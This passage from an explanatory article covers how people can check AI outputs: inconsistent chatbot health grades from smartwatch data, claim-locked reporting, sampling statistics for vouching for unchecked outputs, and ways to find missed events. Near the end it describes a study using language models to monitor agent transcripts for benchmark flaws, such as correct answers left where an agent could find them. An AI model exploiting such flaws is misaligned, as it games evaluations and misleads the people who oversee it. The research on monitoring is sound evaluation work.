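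One reasonable objection to this scoring is that the simple instructions asked for possible causes, and people who ask why they slept badly usually want suggestions. But an explanation next to a chart of someone's own sleep looks like a finding from the data, whereas a friend's suggestion that exams were to blame sounds like a guess. The problem is worse because many of the days defined as unusual may have had no particular cause. If a student's figures follow a bell curve, about one day in six will fall at least one standard deviation below average by chance.

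The scores warrant some caution. Two of the researchers independently read 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether there was any overreach. The published agreement figures compare only these two people, so they do not show how often either would have agreed with Claude. The study also did not test whether readers notice overreach or believe it.

### Ten years of Apple Watch data

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a part of ChatGPT that connects to a user's health data. Soon afterward, in January 2026, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT access to 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements from his Apple Watch and asked for a simple score for heart health and longevity. ChatGPT gave him an F, then raised the grade to a D after he connected his medical records, according to his article in The Philadelphia Inquirer,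 *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

Fowler's doctor disagreed, and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably would not pay for an extra fitness test. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the assessment baseless. Much of it rested on VO2 max, the greatest amount of oxygen the body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly takes a treadmill and a mask. The watch only estimates it, and independent researchers have found estimates averaging 13% too low. Claude, which graded Fowler's heart a C, also accepted that figure too readily.

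When Fowler had ChatGPT plot his resting heart rate, he noticed large swings whenever he had bought a new watch. Apple told him that it keeps improving its measurements, which would explain a jump without any change in his heart. ChatGPT treated the figures as if they reflected only his health. Anyone who knew when he bought the watches could have spotted the problem on the chart, but not from a letter grade.

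Fowler then asked the same question several more times, and ChatGPT's grades ranged from F to B. In some conversations its answers ignored his age, his gender or recent blood tests that it had access to. Claude's grades varied less, between C and B-.

Doctors have no reference label for checking a letter grade, because nobody has defined what a B in heart health means. Repeating the request was still a useful check, since an F and a B could not both be right for the same heart. OpenAI said it could not reproduce such large swings, but that ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next. It said it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Anthropic said some variation is inherent in chatbots. Both companies stressed that their products do not provide a diagnosis.

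ChatGPT's health features opened to adults in the United States in July 2026. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the new version builds on feedback from early testers. Users can also review and update relevant health details, which may help if the chatbot forgets their age. In *Anthropic's health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*, Deans (2026) reports that Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's health lead, thinks AI can already help with administrative work, but that acting for patients requires more complete records and stronger validation. Fowler tested early versions on one person, so his grades are a poor guide to either product's output today.

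### What makes a summary checkable

Kodathala and colleagues built AskWearables so that the model that answers the user doesn't have to do the arithmetic. One language model turns the question into a precise query without seeing any health data. Ordinary, tested code runs the query and returns a short packet with the result, the dates it covers and any warnings. The answering model only has to put the packet into words.

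Across the nine models, the share of correct answers rose from 83% with raw data to 97% with these packets. Most of the gain came from weaker models. Llama-3.3-70B rose from 63% to 98%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had little room to improve. The researchers wrote these questions themselves, and AskWearables did less well on PHIA, a set of questions published by others. Its first version answered 50% of the answerable PHIA questions correctly, compared with 56% with raw data, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 65% with raw data to 45%. About half the errors occurred because the system's privacy rules withheld the figure needed to answer the question.

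PHIA also shows why a computed number needs its definition beside it. Its answer key uses eight days of data for a question about the last seven, and treats time in bed as sleep. Someone who counts seven days and only the time asleep will get a different number from the same readings, though the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

A checkable summary also has to identify missing data. One of the invented people had no step data for three of the last seven days. The packet gave a total of 29,680 steps with a note that it covered only four days, so the true total for the week was unknown. Mistral-small-3.1 reported this correctly, but Llama-3.3-70B, given the same packet, reported 29,680 as the total for the week. On questions that the data could not answer, models acknowledged this in 41 of 45 attempts with packets and 31 of 45 with raw data. In a test with real Fitbit records the result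 reversed, with 3 of 48 attempts with packets and 12 with raw data. It would be safer for the software to show the warning directly to the reader, since a model may omit it.

Data can be missing before any calculation starts. When Claude became available on the Apple Watch in December 2026, *Apple Watch gets Claude* (the5krunner, 2026) reported that data from the sports companies COROS and Stryd came through but Strava's never did. A runner who keeps everything in Strava would need to know that before reading a summary of the month's training. Users should also be told about changes of device. AskWearables warns of them and starts a new personal baseline for each device, which would have helped with Fowler's watches.

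The reader then needs a way to trace each claim back to the evidence. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, tested this on investigator-style reports about the contents of two Android phones. They split six reports written by three models into 612 *atomic claims*, each stating a single fact, and compared every claim with the records. The records supported 424 claims. Another 163 had no support, four contradicted the records, four were overstated or incomplete, and 17 contained nothing to check.

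For one phone, all three models included all 27 facts that the researchers had said a report should include, but many of their references were invalid. Gemini gave 168 valid references out of 189, Qwen 145 out of 189 and Llama none out of 135. Of Llama's 142 claims about that phone, 85 were true, but to confirm one, a reader would have had to search 2,192 records without a valid reference. The models also made 65 claims about the other phone, although the researchers had ruled that nothing in its data justified a reportable finding.

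This kind of checking is slow and still depends on judgement. Six reports produced about a hundred claims each, and two rounds of assessment gave the same label to only 494 of the 612 claims. The researchers had to settle the other 118 one by one.

Repeated runs take less work because they need no reference labels. Kodathala and colleagues asked six models 20 questions about sleep, five times each. All five answers were identical for 49% of the questions when the models were given raw data, and for 86% when they were given packets.

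Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, went further and reduced what the model is free to decide. In their method, software first draws up a list of the claims that a report may make. Each entry contains the source, the numbers, the direction of the effect and the strongest wording allowed. Ordinary code writes the numbers, and the language model adds only the sentences that connect them. The researchers call this *claim-locked reporting*. They measured how much the numbers in two reports on the same results overlap:

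overlap = numbers that appear in both reports ÷ numbers that appear in either.

If one report contains 72, 188 and 14 and the other 72, 188 and 9, the overlap is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. In reports on brain scans, the average overlap was 32.3% when the model wrote freely, 61.1% when it chose which numbers to put into fixed sentences, and 98.5% with claim-locked reporting. In a separate test on clinical trials, free writing reversed the direction of the result in 14 of the 117 reports that stated one clearly, for example by turning a decrease into an increase. Claim-locked reporting reversed none of 116. One of the reversed reports received a perfect score on a widely used automatic measure because its numbers were correct.

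Fan and colleagues did not test their method on readings from wearables or home sensors, though nothing in the idea seems to rule it out. They point out that a stable report can still be wrong. If the software that compiles the list uses the wrong threshold or misses an event, every version of the report will repeat the mistake, so comparing the versions will not reveal it.

### One sentence traced to its readings

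One summary from the dementia study stated that a patient's systolic blood pressure had been abnormally high, had peaked at 150 mmHg and had stayed high from 13:00 to 13:30. Shukla and colleagues list the following readings from that day:

| Time | Systolic pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| 14:36 | 188 |
| 17:18 | 183 |
| 17:41 | 181 |
| 17:42 | 177 and 173 |
| 17:45 | 174 |
| 17:55 | 178 |

The sentence contains four claims. The first, that the pressure was abnormally high, is right because every listed reading is above the threshold of 140. The second gives the wrong peak, since the highest reading was 188. The third, that the pressure stayed high, may be right. All the listed readings from 17:18 to 17:55 are high, and those 37 minutes satisfy the 30-minute rule if no unlisted reading in between was lower. The fourth gives the wrong time for the episode, more than an hour before the peak.

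A summary that a doctor could check would say that systolic pressure was above 140 mmHg at six listed times between 14:36 and 17:55, with a peak of 188 at 14:36, and that the list has no reading between 14:36 and 17:18. It would link to the readings so the doctor could also consider whether the cuff was working properly.

The original sentence would count as a success under the recall rule because it named the right vital sign and called it abnormal. Some of the abnormalities that count towards the 45.7% could have equally wrong values and times. Tracing the sentence also doesn't show whether the summary left out anything else from that day, such as a fast pulse in the evening. To check that, someone would have to apply the threshold rules to all the day's readings and compare the results with the whole summary.

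## How many outputs must a person check to vouch for the rest?

A doctor needs a few minutes to compare one sentence about blood pressure with seven readings, so nobody can check every output of a service that produces 10 million a year. But a person can check a random sample and use simple mathematics to calculate an upper limit on how many of the other outputs are likely to be wrong. The number of checks needed depends mostly on how strong a claim the person wants to make about the unchecked outputs.

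### When every check comes out clean

Suppose that a share p of all outputs is wrong. One output picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of correct outputs is unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so the limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

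For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who had never had a serious complication with a particular operation. A surgeon with no deaths in 50 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 6%.

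The table applies the rule to 10 million outputs, with ten seconds for each check.

| Random checks, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors still possible in 10 million | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 50 minutes |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 8 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 83 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 833 hours |

A perfect score on 300 checks is compatible with 100,000 errors. At ten seconds per check, the last row takes one person about 21 working weeks. Ten seconds may be enough for a photograph of a deer, but it is optimistic for many kinds of output. For 300 complete two-week heart recordings, reading them at one beat per second would take about 65 working years.

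One error raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to 6.3/n, so someone who finds one error in 300,000 checks can claim only that fewer than 1.6 outputs in 100,000 are wrong. The checker also has to fix the number of checks beforehand or use a method designed for repeated looks, because continuing until the figures look good enough gives a bad system several chances to pass.

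The limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper limits to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. For example, if system A makes no errors in 300 checks and system B makes three in 3,000, the upper limits are 1% for A and about 0.26% for B. A hospital that treated these limits as the error rates would buy B, even though A has made no errors. The limits differ mostly because B has had ten times as many checks.

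### Why the size of the archive hardly matters

The total number of outputs does not appear in the rule of three. Many people find this hard to believe, because 300 checks seem a lot for a thousand outputs and absurdly few for 10 million. The formula for the uncertainty of an error rate shows why the intuition is wrong. With n random checks from an archive of N outputs,

standard error = √[(1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/n],

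and about 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The size of the archive enters only through n/N, the share that people have checked. If 5% of outputs are wrong and someone checks 1,000 of them, the margin is 1.28 percentage points for an archive of 10,000 and 1.35 for an archive of 10 million. Making the sample four times as large, on the other hand, cuts the margin in half.

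*The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review of AI-generated data in economics, reaches the same conclusion for archives so large that people can label only a tiny share. The precision of the result depends mainly on the number of labels.

The size of the archive does affect the number of errors. If an archive grows a thousandfold, the same 300 clean checks still limit the error rate to 1%, but that rate now allows a thousand times as many wrong outputs. Keeping the number of errors under the same limit would take about a thousand times as many checks. A larger archive therefore needs more checking when each error does harm, as when a missed heart rhythm affects a patient, but not when only the error rate matters, as with a forest statistic.

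### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Long before AI, factories made batches of screws or shells that inspectors could not test one by one, so they used *acceptance sampling*. An inspector checks a fixed number of items from each batch and accepts the batch if no more than a set number are faulty. The same procedure works for a week of labels from a camera network.

A plan that rejects a batch for a single error will reject many good batches. The table compares it with a less strict plan. Both accept only about one in twenty batches that have a 1% error rate.

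| Plan | Chance of accepting a batch with 0.1% errors | Chance of accepting a batch with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 300 checks, no errors allowed | 74% | 5% |
| 775 checks, up to three errors allowed | 99% | 5% |

With the stricter plan, about a quarter of the good batches fail, and somebody has to recheck or reprocess them needlessly. The other plan needs more than twice as many checks but avoids nearly all of that extra work. Which plan takes less work overall depends on how much work each rejection creates.

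Resubmitting a bad batch increases the chance that it will eventually be accepted. If each inspection uses a new sample and has a 5% chance of accepting the batch, the batch has a roughly even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Inspectors therefore need to know what has changed since the last rejection.

### Checking some groups more heavily

With a purely random sample, people mostly check ordinary cases. A *stratified sample* is drawn at random from each defined group, or stratum, so that people can check small or risky groups more heavily.

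For maps made from satellite images, Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2013), in *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change*, recommend 50 to 100 checks for each rare class, with the remainder divided among the common classes by area. In their hypothetical example, the map shows deforestation on 2% of the land, and the plan allows for 641 checks. If the checks were spread in proportion to area, only about 13 would fall on land marked as deforested, too few to estimate well how often the map is right there. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, give similar advice for reading records of chatbot conversations. If mental health crises make up only 5% of the conversations but are critical to the assessment, people should read more of them than a random sample would include.

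Uneven sampling is safe as long as every unit has some chance of selection and the checker knows that chance for each unit selected, so that the calculation can give less weight to heavily checked groups. Dell and Rambachan note that researchers looking for a rare topic often break the first condition by labeling only texts that contain certain keywords, which leaves them with no information about the AI's errors on the other texts. Checking only the recordings that a heart monitor flagged has the same problem. It is better to give a higher chance of selection to cases where the model is unsure, or where several models disagree, and a lower but known chance to everything else.

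### Correcting the area of cleared forest

People can use random checks to correct a total as well as to measure errors. Suppose an AI-made map shows 50,000 of 1,000,000 hectares as cleared forest. Experts closely examine 200 random points that the map marks as cleared and 200 that it marks as intact.

| | Marked as cleared | Marked as intact |
|---|---|---|
| Area on the map | 50,000 ha | 950,000 ha |
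| Points checked | 200 | 200 |
| Points that were really cleared | 180 | 4 |
| Estimated cleared area | 45,000 ha | 19,000 ha |

The map was right at 90% of the "cleared" points, so about 45,000 of those 50,000 hectares were really cleared. At 2% of the "intact" points the forest had gone, and 2% of 950,000 hectares is 19,000. The corrected total is

0.05 × 180/200 + 0.95 × 4/200 = 0.064, or 64,000 hectares.

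For the uncertainty, the formula that Olofsson and colleagues recommend squares each group's share of the area and multiplies it by p(1 − p)/(n − 1):

- marked as cleared: 0.05² × 0.90 × 0.10/199 ≈ 0.0000011
- marked as intact: 0.95² × 0.02 × 0.98/199 ≈ 0.0000889

The square root of the sum is about 0.0095. Multiplying by 1.96 and by 1,000,000 hectares gives a margin of about 18,600 hectares, so the cleared area probably lies between 45,400 and 82,600 hectares.

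The map's figure of 50,000 lies inside that range, so the checks have not proved it too low, but they do show that no one should rely on it heavily. Nearly 99% of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the points marked as intact. The experts found four errors there, and one more or one fewer would change the total by 4,750 hectares. Moving 150 of the checks from the "cleared" points to the "intact" ones would reduce the margin to about 14,600 hectares if the error rates stayed the same. But the experts would then know less precisely how often a "cleared" label is right, which might matter more to an inspector who has to visit those places.

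The raw counts overstate the map's error. The experts found errors at 24 of 400 points, or 6%, but half of the points came from only 5% of the land. When each point is weighted by the area it represents, the map is wrong on an estimated 2.4% of the area.

The current international guidelines, *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), advise against estimating areas by counting map pixels. They recommend setting aside at least 30% of a mapping project's budget for assessing accuracy. They also report that many published maps come without public reference data, so outsiders cannot repeat the assessment.

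This method could help with the two maps of Moroccan farmland that disagreed about tree cover. If people checked enough random points on the ground, they could correct the area from each map, and the two corrected figures should agree within their margins of error. But the correction depends heavily on accurate reference labels. If the experts mistook just 1% of intact land for cleared land, that error alone would add more than 9,000 hectares to the total in the example above.

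### Prediction-powered inference

The same idea works for averages of any kind. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), combines many AI outputs with a small number of reference labels:

estimate = average output over all N cases + average of (reference label − output) over n checked cases.

Suppose an AI counts the animals in 100,000 photographs and finds an average of 2.0 per photograph. People recount the animals in 500 of those photographs, chosen at random, and find that the AI's counts are too low by an average of 0.3. The corrected average is 2.3. Even a large bias in the AI's counts does not bias the result, because the checks measure that bias and the correction removes it.

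A good AI makes the estimate more precise. If the true counts vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 2, then 500 human counts alone give a standard error of 2/√500 ≈ 0.09. If the AI's errors vary with a standard deviation of only 0.5, the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.5/√500 ≈ 0.02. People would have to count 8,000 photographs to get the same precision without the AI.

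Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the formula is identical to the *difference estimator*, which survey statisticians published in 1976. Angelopoulos and colleagues had already said so in their section on related work. The forest calculation is a stratified version of it, which starts from the map's 5%, subtracts 0.5 percentage points for false clearing and adds 1.9 points for missed clearing, giving 6.4%. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) applies the approach to government statistics and notes that the difference estimator is unbiased however good or bad the predictions are, provided that the prediction method does not depend on the sample. If the same labels train the AI and correct its estimate, the calculation has to allow for that.

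A later version, known as PPI++, adds a number λ that controls how much the AI's outputs count:

estimate = average label + λ × (average output over all cases − average output over checked cases).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the AI's outputs. The better those outputs are, the closer λ should be to 1. Mozer also matches this version to an older method from survey statistics, the generalised regression estimator.

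For yes-or-no questions, Dell and Rambachan say that a couple of hundred careful labels are often enough if the AI is reasonably accurate. They give a formula for how many labels alone would match the precision of the labels and AI outputs combined. In a very large archive, that number is close to n/(1 − ρ²), where n is the number of labels and ρ is the correlation between outputs and reference labels. With 200 labels, a correlation of 0.9 gives the precision of about 1,050 labels, but a correlation of 0.5 gives only about 270. The formula applies to estimating an average, and 200 checks that find no errors still cannot show that the error rate is below 1.5%.

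Correcting an average does not correct any individual output, and applying one correction to every group can create false differences between groups. Suppose two forests each have ten bird calls an hour. The AI detects nine in the open forest and seven in the dense one, where leaves muffle the sound. If people check equal numbers of recordings from both and pool the results, the average correction is two calls. The corrected figures are 11 and 9, so the open forest seems to have more birds. Mozer shows that extra labels do not reduce this bias. Calculating a separate correction for each forest removes it, but each forest then needs its own sample.

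An AI can also assess another AI's work, with a small sample of human labels to correct its judgements. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested software that removes references to race from police reports. They used a language model to find anything the software had left in, and corrected the model's judgements with a small stratified sample of human labels. They estimated that 3.3% of the processed reports still contained something that the law required the software to remove. The prosecutors' offices using the software, which could report only the errors that somebody had noticed, had reported incomplete removal in 0.698% of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the test left out short reports and counted a single slip as a failure.

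### Accepting outputs above a confidence threshold

Many AI systems give each output a confidence score. An obvious way to save work is to accept outputs above a threshold and send the others to people. Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026), in *BatteryLake*, use this method to organise published data on how batteries age. An AI extracts facts such as a battery's chemistry from documents, and experts review the uncertain ones. If the reviewers are always right, the share of errors left in the whole collection is

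remaining errors = share accepted automatically × error rate among accepted outputs.

Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of 10 million outputs, and 0.5% of the accepted outputs are wrong. That leaves 45,000 errors, and people must review the other million outputs, which takes about 2,800 hours at ten seconds each. A stricter threshold might accept 70% with an error rate of 0.1%, which leaves 7,000 errors but requires about 8,300 hours of review. The right choice depends on how serious an error would be. In the battery collection, facts that identify a battery have a stricter threshold than minor descriptive details.

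This works only if people know the error rate above the threshold, which they cannot learn from the scores alone. Scores are *calibrated* if outputs with a score of 0.99 are right 99% of the time. Calibration can fail on new equipment or unfamiliar cases, and errors may then receive high scores and go unreviewed. Reviewers can detect this problem by also checking a random sample of the accepted outputs. In the first example, 3,000 clean checks among the nine million accepted outputs would limit the remaining errors to about 9,000. Teams that review only low-confidence cases save those eight hours but have no direct evidence about the outputs they rely on.

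### Bird calls and robot demonstrations

Ecologists leave recorders running in forests for months and use BirdNET, an AI model that recognises birds by sound, to give each short clip a score for each species. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the bird was there, and the same score can mean different things for an owl and a warbler. Ecologists therefore often listen to clips from across the range of scores for each species and note how many are right. They then choose a threshold above which, say, 95% of clips contain the bird. That figure does not measure how many real calls score below the threshold. Raising the threshold makes the accepted clips more reliable but discards more real calls.

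Motion-triggered cameras take huge numbers of pictures of moving grass. Projects commonly use an AI detector to set aside the empty pictures so people can spend their time identifying animals. If a detector sets aside 900,000 pictures and a person finds no animal in 300 of them chosen at random, up to about 9,000 could still contain one. A check of this size may be acceptable for counting deer but useless for finding the last few animals of a rare species.

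Checks on robot data follow a more elaborate version of the same practice. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) describes a robot-training dataset of more than 4.32 million recordings of people doing manual tasks with sensor-equipped grippers. Software reconstructs the movements and then replays them on a simulated robot. About 98% of recordings pass each stage, and about 96% pass both. An AI model then writes descriptions, marks where each part of a task begins and ends, and gives every label a confidence score. People inspect samples, concentrating on recordings with automatic warnings, low confidence or unusual patterns. The system stores who or what produced each label, whether a person reviewed it, and any corrections.

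Checking the recordings that looked suspicious is a sensible way to find and fix errors, but it cannot measure how many remain. The 96% figure is the share of movements the software could reconstruct and replay, not a measure of whether a description should say "cup" or "bowl". An error rate from the suspicious recordings would overstate the rate in the others, or miss errors that don't look suspicious. Adding a random sample of the unflagged recordings would take little time. The collection contains about 20,000 hours, so the average recording lasts about 17 seconds. Watching 3,000 of them would take about 14 hours, and if all their labels were right, at most about one in 1,000 of the unflagged recordings could be wrong.

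### Where random checks fail

A random sample can miss rare errors. If one output in a million is wrong, an archive of 10 million contains about ten errors. Someone who checks 300,000 outputs at random, which takes 833 hours, has only a 26% chance of seeing any of them. Finding such errors requires a search that targets outputs likely to be wrong.

A low overall error rate can also hide errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose a heart monitor is wrong for 30% of people with pacemakers and 0.2% of everyone else. If 1% of patients have a pacemaker, the overall error rate is 0.5%. A random sample of 1,000 patients would include about ten with pacemakers, and the monitor would be wrong for about three of them, which a reviewer might easily attribute to chance. A stratified sample would reveal the problem at once, but only if someone had thought to check people with pacemakers as a separate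 group.

Clustering causes a different problem when checkers sample in clusters too. Imagine that they examine ten outputs from each of 30 devices and find no errors. If a faulty device gets everything wrong, the other nine checks on each device add nothing. The sample is then worth 30 checks instead of 300, and the limit on the share of faulty devices is about 10%. Usually the truth lies somewhere in between. A common approximation divides the number of checks by

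1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of checks per device and r measures how alike the errors on one device are, from 0 to 1. With ten checks per device and r = 0.5, 300 checks are worth about 55. Drawing outputs at random from the entire archive avoids this loss. It does not change who suffers, though. An error rate of 0.1% could mean an occasional slip for everyone or a useless monitor for one patient in a thousand.

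All these limits apply only to the outputs that were sampled from, not to later ones. Suppose a hospital checks 25 random outputs a month, and a software update halfway through the year raises the error rate from zero to 1%. There is still a 22% chance that all 300 checks that year find no errors. Comparing results month by month helps detect large changes, but 25 checks a month are too few to detect a small one. In principle, every new version of the software needs its own sample. A company that released weekly updates and wanted to show an error rate below 1 in 100,000 each time would need 833 hours of checking per release.

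The most common failure is probably a sample that does not represent the outputs in question. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) says that prediction-powered inference with surveys requires labelled and unlabelled data that represent the same population. Satellite projects often break this rule. Dell and Rambachan point out that people use satellites to study poverty or crops partly because some places are too remote or dangerous for surveyors. The labels then come from easier places, and the AI may perform worse where nobody can check it. Testing on held-out data does not solve the problem, because those data also come from the easier places. Tyukavina and colleagues urge caution in using a map for one region if its makers have validated it only globally.

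Even a properly random sample can become unrepresentative when some of the chosen cases turn out to be impossible to check. Clouds may hide a patch of forest, or noise may obscure a heartbeat. If 30 of 300 chosen outputs are unreadable and the other 270 are correct, it is wrong to report a limit of about 1%. The AI could have got every unreadable case wrong. In this worst case, and taking the unreadable share as 10%, the limit is

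0.9 × 3/270 + 0.1 = 0.11, or 11%.

The true figure is probably much lower, but the sample provides no evidence for that. Olofsson and colleagues advise mapmakers to report how much of the sample they could not check, so readers can judge for themselves.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems must fail so rarely that no practical amount of checking could prove they do. Designers of life-critical aircraft systems often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, it would still take about 340 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level.

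They also reject using two separately written programs to reduce the testing needed, because nobody can simply assume that the programs fail independently. If they did, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 cases would fail together only once in 10 billion, and testing each to the lower standard would be enough. But a case that is difficult for one program may be difficult for the other. For example, a faint, noisy heartbeat could cause two algorithms to fail for the same reason.

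Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are relatively modest. An argument that Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made in the 1990s shows how modest. Suppose that a system has run for T hours without failing and that the testers began with no particular view of how reliable it was. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is then about

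T/(T + t).

After 10,000 clean hours, the chance of another 10,000 is only about 50%. To be 99% sure of the next 10,000 hours, the testers would need 990,000 clean hours first. They need fewer if they have other reasons to trust the system, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof. But then most of the confidence comes from those reasons, which critics can reasonably question.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe, they would have to drive

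3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Larger fleets can cover the distance much faster, but their operators change the software along the way, so the miles do not all count as evidence for the current version.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that people can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where measurement is possible, developers who only follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Whether it is possible depends on how reliable the system must be. Wildlife photograph labels can be wrong once in 1,000 times without much harm, and one person can test for that error rate in a day. If a single miss by a patient monitor could be fatal, an error-free sample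 is still useful, but the monitor's makers will also need other evidence.

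## How can anyone find out what the system missed?

Missed events are usually so rare among the recordings a patient monitor did not flag that a random check finds none. The figures below are invented for a service that checks 1,000,000 recordings for one dangerous heart rhythm.

| | Rhythm present | Rhythm absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,400 | 998,500 |

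The system finds 900 of 1,000 real events, a sensitivity of 90%. Suppose that cardiologists check 1,000 unflagged recordings at random. The chance that they find no miss is

(1 − 100/998,500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Nine times out of ten, then, the check comes out clean. By the rule of three, a clean result limits the misses to about 3 in every 1,000 unflagged recordings, which allows for almost 3,000 missed events. The sensitivity could be as low as

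900 ÷ (900 + 2,996) ≈ 23%.

Checking more recordings uncovers misses slowly. To find ten of the 100 misses, the cardiologists would need to read about 100,000 recordings, each up to two weeks long. They can do better by searching where misses are likely, comparing two readers' findings, planting known events in the data, or checking what later happened to the patients.

### Searching where misses are likely

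Many systems give every recording a score and flag those above a threshold. The recordings they miss often score just below it. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged recordings contain 80 of the 100 misses. A reviewer who checks a random 1,000 of those recordings will find about eight misses. Each checked recording represents ten, so the estimate for the group is about 80.

The cardiologists now know that the system misses events and that its sensitivity is probably no better than about 92%. They still know little about the other 988,500 recordings. If they check 1,000 of those and find no missed events, nearly 3,000 misses could remain, and the sensitivity could still be as low as about 23%.

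The system may give very low scores to events it does not recognise, so its score is a poor guide to finding them. Other signs of risk can help reviewers choose what to check, such as a noisy trace, a new type of device or a pacemaker. Some heart monitors have a button that patients press when they feel unwell, and a recording with several presses but no reported event is worth checking again.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it is to find enough rare cases. The researchers were looking for flaws in tests of what AI agents can do, such as a correct answer left in the files where the agent works. The evidence is in step-by-step transcripts of each attempt, which are too long for people to read in bulk. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged suspected violations, and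 people checked a sample.

The researchers calculated that a useful estimate of a model's sensitivity requires about 100 confirmed violations. If one transcript in ten contains a violation, people have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many. The researchers therefore sampled flagged and unflagged transcripts separately, aiming for 25 of each from every test, and weighted each transcript by the number it represented. They still had trouble reaching 100. For broken tools, people confirmed only ten violations, and the estimate of GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 74%, with a range of 42% to 100%.

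Weighting can change the result substantially. People confirmed that 20 transcripts had unclear instructions about the answer format, and GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of them, or 70%. Its estimated sensitivity fell to 25% after weighting, because each miss found in a thinly sampled group counted for many transcripts that nobody had read. Even 25% may be too high, because the reviewers could see what the models had flagged and may have been less alert to problems in the other transcripts. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have overlooked some violations.

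### Two readers for every heartbeat

A second reader who goes through all the data can find misses without anyone guessing where they are. Johnson and colleagues used this approach to compare technicians with DeepRhythmAI, a model made by Medicalgorithmics. They used recordings from 14,606 patients in the United States who wore a heart monitor for an average of 14 days between 2016 and 2019. One of 167 technicians had read each recording as part of normal care, with help from older software. The researchers later ran the AI on the same recordings, none of which had been used to train it.

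A program then searched the recordings in random order for abnormal rhythms that the AI, the technician or both had reported, and cut out 34-second strips. For each type of rhythm, it took at most one strip per reader from any patient. The final sample had 5,235 events, including 2,236 critical ones, such as atrial fibrillation lasting at least 30 seconds or a pause of at least 3.5 seconds. Seventeen panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, provided the reference labels without knowing which reader had reported what. Each expert labelled every beat alone, and then the panel settled disagreements. Johnson and colleagues put the total work at more than 1,500 hours.

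One study counted a miss only when a reader reported none of a rhythm's episodes in a recording. A reader who found five of seven episodes had not missed the diagnosis, because finding the other two would not have changed the patient's treatment.

| Critical rhythms | AI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 71.3% | 82.7% |
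| False alarms per 1,000 days of recording | 12 | 5 |

The AI missed far fewer diagnoses than the technicians but raised more false alarms, about one in six recordings compared with one in 14. It did worst on ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart. When it reported an episode of at least ten seconds, it was right only 27% of the time, compared with 68% for the technicians. Johnson and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because the doctor who receives them can correct them.

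The gap was wider on longer recordings. Technicians missed 7.8 times as many diagnoses as the AI on recordings of one or two days, 9.1 times as many on three to seven days, and 17.9 times as many on eight days or more. The margins of error overlap, so the trend is not certain, but it fits the researchers' suggestion that time pressure and too much information affect people but not software.

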